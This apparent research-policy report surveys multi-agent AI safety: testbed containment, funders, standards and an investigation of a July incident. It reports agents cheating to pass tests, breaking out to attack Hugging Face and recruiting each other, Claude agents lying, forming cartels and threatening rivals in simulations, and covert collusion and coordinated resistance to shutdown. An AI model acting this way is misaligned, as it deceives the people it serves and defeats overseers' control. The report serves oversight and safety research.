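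Running a scenario more times won't reveal dangers that the scenario leaves out. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) found that three safety benchmarks for AI agents missed more than 20% of unsafe patterns of interaction.

Some behaviour takes time to appear. In the orchard game, teams of Opus 5.5 agents did best in the second round, but from the third round on, almost all of them wrote in their notes that holding back wasn't worthwhile. A test that ended after two rounds would have made them look more cooperative than they were.

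In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could propose rules, vote on them and punish one another. All the towns had the same roles and starting conditions, but their outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the whole population. The differences were visible within the first week, so a week-long test might give useful warning of longer-term trouble. But each town was run only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If researchers saved the state of a long run, they could test several remedies on the same established group without repeating the first two weeks each time.

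### Keeping a test from becoming an incident

Tests in which many capable agents work for days on hard tasks are the most likely to reveal dangerous behaviour, but also the most likely to cause harm outside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. The test environment therefore has to contain the agents even if they try to get out. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for single agents, 4,461 of 6,560 runs triggered at least one predefined warning sign. None of the tasks involved real users or public services, but the agents could have reached the network. Cutting off network access is much stronger protection than relying on tasks that give agents no reason to go online.

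Live trials carry more of this risk by design. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents off personal computers but gave them real email accounts and few limits on what they could run. Akkil and colleagues allowed some internet access so the agents could respond to real news and weather. The same setups would be more dangerous with a model better at breaking into computers.

The shop should block outside connections to and from its own testbed, using equipment the agents can't reconfigure. The testbed should contain invented customers and passwords that work nowhere else. The shop should treat every shared service as a possible way for agents to send messages, including the server that supplies software. The agents need an approved way to report that a task is impossible. A person should watch the first runs, which should be small and have strict limits on time and spending.

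The shop also needs a separate emergency stop. If it is testing whether an order to stop reaches all seventeen agents, it can't rely on that order to end a run that goes wrong. It could cut the power to the machines instead, since losing a copy of the payment system would do little harm.

Strict isolation makes a test less realistic, and agents that can't reach the bank may be more likely to suspect that the shop is fake. A simulated bank would help, though it might not make the same mistakes as the real one. Once the agents have done well in the isolated tests, the shop could let them issue real refunds of a few dollars, with a person approving each one.

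## Who is working on these failures, and what could they deliver soon?

Charities, government agencies, standards bodies and AI companies all run programmes relevant to groups of agents. The first useful results will probably be shared testbeds and better ways to prove who authorised an agent, and both could arrive in 2027. Coordinated shutdown gets less attention: several programmes mention parts of it, but none lists a timed shutdown of a whole live group as a published aim.

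### The research funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the charity behind Hammond and colleagues' list of multi-agent risks. It began with a $15 million grant from a fund now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025). Its early grants were mostly about how agents can learn to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed twelve grants by the end of that year, including $500,000 for a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies the game theory of cooperation and $347,424 for a University of Michigan project to standardise how researchers measure cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) later listed five more, including a study of how models acquire goals such as spite. None of the seventeen grants is mainly about stopping or monitoring groups of agents.

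The Cooperative AI Foundation said in its advertisement for a *Chief Executive Officer* that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its research priorities might need to change. It chose Brigit Goebelbecker, who was due to join from AISI in October 2026.

Some newer researchers already work on problems of control. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the Cooperative AI Foundation picked 14 fellows from 240 applicants. One will study the internal computations that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build a testbed with "honeypot" agents, which act as bait to reveal patterns of collusion. Money could limit such projects. According to the foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, fellows get $7,000 a year for computing and conferences combined, and nothing for living costs. The investigation of the July incident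 cost roughly $300 per transcript, and at that rate the full $7,000 would pay for about 23 transcripts.

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a fund of up to $10 million with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants of up to $300,000 and grants of $300,000 to $1 million, each for one or two years. Ten grants of the largest size would use up the money. The funders planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026, so most final results would come in late 2027 or 2028.

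Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, puts testbeds first because without realistic and repeatable ones, researchers can't easily compare anything else. A good testbed should also come with an explanation of when to trust its results. One suggestion is to train small models to imitate frontier agents, which would make large groups affordable to run. But a small model that copies an agent's ordinary work may not copy its rare misbehaviour, so researchers would first have to compare the small models with the frontier agents in small groups.

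The rest of the agenda covers how groups of agents behave, the infrastructure they use to deal with one another, and oversight. It includes tests of whether agents coordinate to resist shutdown, tools for tracing a failure through a delegation chain, ways for others to verify that a permission has been withdrawn, and limits on how fast agents may act. For infrastructure, the funders want researchers to attack and strengthen the protocols that companies already use, because they think new protocols would struggle to displace them.

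The call's weak point is that it concentrates on agents that belong to different principals, although Schmidt Sciences acknowledges that most groups today have a single principal. OpenAI, for example, ran every agent known to have taken part in the July attack. The funders expect the market to solve some problems and want to fund work on the ones it won't. That division makes sense only if companies test their own groups of agents properly, and their customers have little way of knowing whether they do.

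Other funders support a few related projects. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grantee, the Institute for Decentralized AI, is working on oversight for networks of agents. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security favours tools that people can try in real settings over purely theoretical work.

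### Two British programmes

ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the largest programme on groups of agents, focuses more on trade than control. It has nearly £50 million to build open-source tools that let agents deal with each other securely. It will test them in the Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run small organisations that make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

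ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects on tools and describes two theory teams. Some of the theory work is on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer. If that worked for refunds, the online shop could check a proof that each payment met its rules instead of trusting the refund agent's report. The shop would still have to write the rules precisely, and nobody had told the refund agent about identical gifts. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), projects last 3 to 18 months, so some tools could be ready for the first contests.

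Attackers who adapt and earn money for succeeding should find more weaknesses than the fixed attack templates in most testbeds. ARIA also intends to score agents on security and how well they do their tasks. But an agent that stops to ask its principal will often lose business to one that doesn't, so the contest could reward agents for carrying on without asking unless the organisers also score how quickly a team obeys an order to stop.

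The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, says that OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this and that a second round would follow. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

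British public money does fund work on groups of agents. On paper, Scaling Trust is almost twice the size of the Alignment Project's first round. But making payments between agents secure doesn't help anyone stop those agents. The totals also can't simply be added up, because ARIA and Schmidt Sciences also support the Alignment Project.

### Principles and standards

Guidance can reach companies sooner than new research because much of the guidance describes what some companies already do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) summarises points of agreement among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei who took part as individuals. Its priorities include tests in which people attack several agents working together, and monitoring that could detect a coordinated campaign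 by many agents.

A companion report by Casper and Mindermann gives ten principles for managing agents. The principle on multi-agent stability advises companies to test how agents behave together, even if each has passed its own tests. It cites limits that Anthropic places on one of its products, such as how many agents may run at once and how far they may delegate. The principle on interruptibility puts the stop control outside the agent's reach and makes whoever runs the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. Those are two parts of a coordinated shutdown, but the principle mostly addresses single agents and doesn't explain how to find every sub-agent or confirm that all the work has ended. Casper and Mindermann describe practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than the others.

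The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers security, identity and how agents from different makers work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported consultations in March and April. NIST had also asked for advice on securing agents, and treated threats from several agents as a separate kind of risk. In its reply, OpenAI argued that the order and combination of an agent's actions may cause an incident without any single failure.

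China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has its own category for multi-agent threats. The category includes false information that spreads from agent to agent, conflicts that leave agents deadlocked, and overloaded resources. The committee is also drafting a basic specification for agent safety.

The most valuable early standard for the shop would cover credentials that its bank and courier refuse once the shop cancels them. The technology largely exists, but a standard works only if companies follow it. Casper and Mindermann note that some popular agents ignore even robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should not access.

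### What only the developers can test

Developers can change how a model is trained and test whether that changes its behaviour in a group. Anthropic has done this with Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing simulated businesses. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in these simulations. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

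This is better evidence of a cause than any study of a finished model could provide. It also shows that training an agent to resist exploitation, a reasonable safety measure, may teach it to exploit others. Anderson expects similar side effects if developers reward each agent on a team for its own contribution, because agents could then gain by exaggerating their work or hiding it from the others.

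Such tests are still rare. According to Anderson, by late August 2026 Vending Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in developers' published reports on their models, apart from some basic ones in Anthropic's report on Opus 5. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that most safety evaluations test models in isolation, and that no laboratory can solve multi-agent safety alone. Outsiders can't retrain Claude or Gemini to check a developer's explanation, so a developer would help most by publishing results from pairs of models that differ only in the suspected cause.

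### Investigating incidents from outside

METR and Redwood Research's work on the July incident could become its own programme. The investigators spent six days on about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which is more than a smaller grant from the $10 million fund would cover. The whole fund would cover the computing for about 25 such investigations.

The method connects messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Investigators can use such records to establish what agents did, roughly in what order, whom they dealt with and what reasons they wrote down. Investigators can also discover behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, such as agents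 recruiting others for experiments likely to end their runs.

The investigators can't establish how common the behaviour is. OpenAI assembled the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and most of the rest by searching for agents that had used the message board. Neither search was designed to find agents that had the same tasks but never came across the board, so the investigators had no proper comparison group.

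Researchers also can't prove a cause from records alone. To find out whether the board or the impossible tasks mattered more, they would have to run the agents again with one of the two removed. They couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it would be worth letting investigators run a copy on an isolated network.

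Short visits are risky as well. For most of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a project stage. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. If it had kept to that plan, the published account might have misidentified the most influential agent in the group.

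The investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill for everything, including the extra visits. A standing agreement would be more reliable if it gave investigators the full records from the first day and let them examine the company's safeguards and response, which were off limits this time.

### Comparing the programmes

Few of these programmes publish a result that would count as failure. The last column of this table suggests one for each:

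| Programme | Failure addressed | Method | Nearest useful result | Result that would show it does not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million fund (Schmidt Sciences and partners) | Group behaviour that tests of single agents miss | Testbeds first, then theory and oversight tools | A testbed in which separate teams can reproduce the same failure | Failures in the testbed do not match those in real groups |
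| Honeypot project (Cooperative AI Foundation fellow) | Hidden collusion | Agents that act as bait | A detection rate and a false-alarm rate | Colluding agents recognise the bait and avoid it |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | Cheating and false authority between different owners' agents | Open-source tools that rival teams attack | A public record of successful attacks in 2027 | Agents with the tools are no harder to cheat than agents without them |
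| Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | Harmful actions by AI systems | Grants in many disciplines | Training or control methods that work on current models | Models improve when tested alone but groups fail as often as before |
| Singapore principles and NIST standards | Uneven practice and untraceable agents | Shared guidance and technical rules | A credential that one company can cancel and others will refuse | Companies comply, but agents stay as hard to trace and stop |
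| Developers' own research | Habits that models learn in training | Changing one part of the training | Published results from matched pairs of models | The habit returns in larger or mixed groups |
| Incident investigation (Wijk and colleagues) | Nobody knows what a group did | Tracing messages and reading transcripts | A faster account based on full records | Two teams with the same records reach different conclusions |

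The honeypots and the credential are the easiest to test, because each needs only a few agents and has a clear measure of success. The Alignment Project would be the hardest to judge, because better models could reduce some group failures but not others.

### Should researchers concentrate on single models?

Organisations make the case for concentrating on single models more through what they do than through what they argue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the Alignment Project the goals of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try, and designing systems that do not try. These goals neither mention groups nor exclude them. OpenAI's changes to training after July also aim mainly at how each model behaves. Neither organisation claims that this work will be enough to make every group safe.

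The best argument for this approach is that every group consists of models, so a better model improves every group that uses it. It also works for groups that nobody planned, which have no orchestrator or safety lead to fix. Anderson, who wants more research on groups, concedes that the agents in July probably wouldn't have found the message board if they hadn't already been looking for ways to cheat. An agent that reported its task as impossible would not have looked for them.

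Anderson and Schmidt Sciences reply that a group of agents is often unsafe even when each member is safe. In the off-switch game, the clearest example, both agents already want what is best for the human and still go ahead without approval, so better values would not help. Similarly, the teams of agents that missed most sepsis cases used models that did much better alone.

Anderson adds that many agents may go wrong at the same time without any of them having a lasting hidden goal. If hundreds of copies of a model work in one company's codebase, something in that codebase could make them all misbehave at once. Showing that the model has no long-term plots would not rule this out. He acknowledges, though, that one study of harmful ideas spreading between agents found the risk easy to reduce at present.

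He is less convincing when he argues that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals. He reasons that an agent with a large goal needs more help and so recruits more, that such goals then spread within the group, and that the most persistent groups survive attempts to remove them. In July, agents did seek help after getting stuck, but as he says, they kept to the modest goal of passing a test. The return of the message board is also weak evidence of persistence, because agents had reinvented it.

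A possible compromise is to test, monitor and stop the whole group as if it were a single agent. Anderson mentions that one could regard the July group this way, as an agent less aligned than its members. The approach works well for the shop, which knows its seventeen agents and controls their machines, but badly when nobody knows what the system includes. OpenAI thought it was running separate tests, so it had not identified a group to evaluate. Schmidt Sciences wants better definitions of when a group counts as an agent, because several existing definitions require either far more observations and experiments than anyone could carry out or descriptions that are hard to apply to real systems.

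Casper and Mindermann argue that companies could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods they already had, which is a problem for both sides. OpenAI's account of the July attack, published later, supports this point, since the company's existing monitors did not run on the tests behind the attack. For incidents like that one, rules and inspections may achieve more than another research grant of either kind. New research on groups is most valuable for the failures that would remain if every company used the best existing methods, such as those that arise when two well-behaved agents have principals who want incompatible things.
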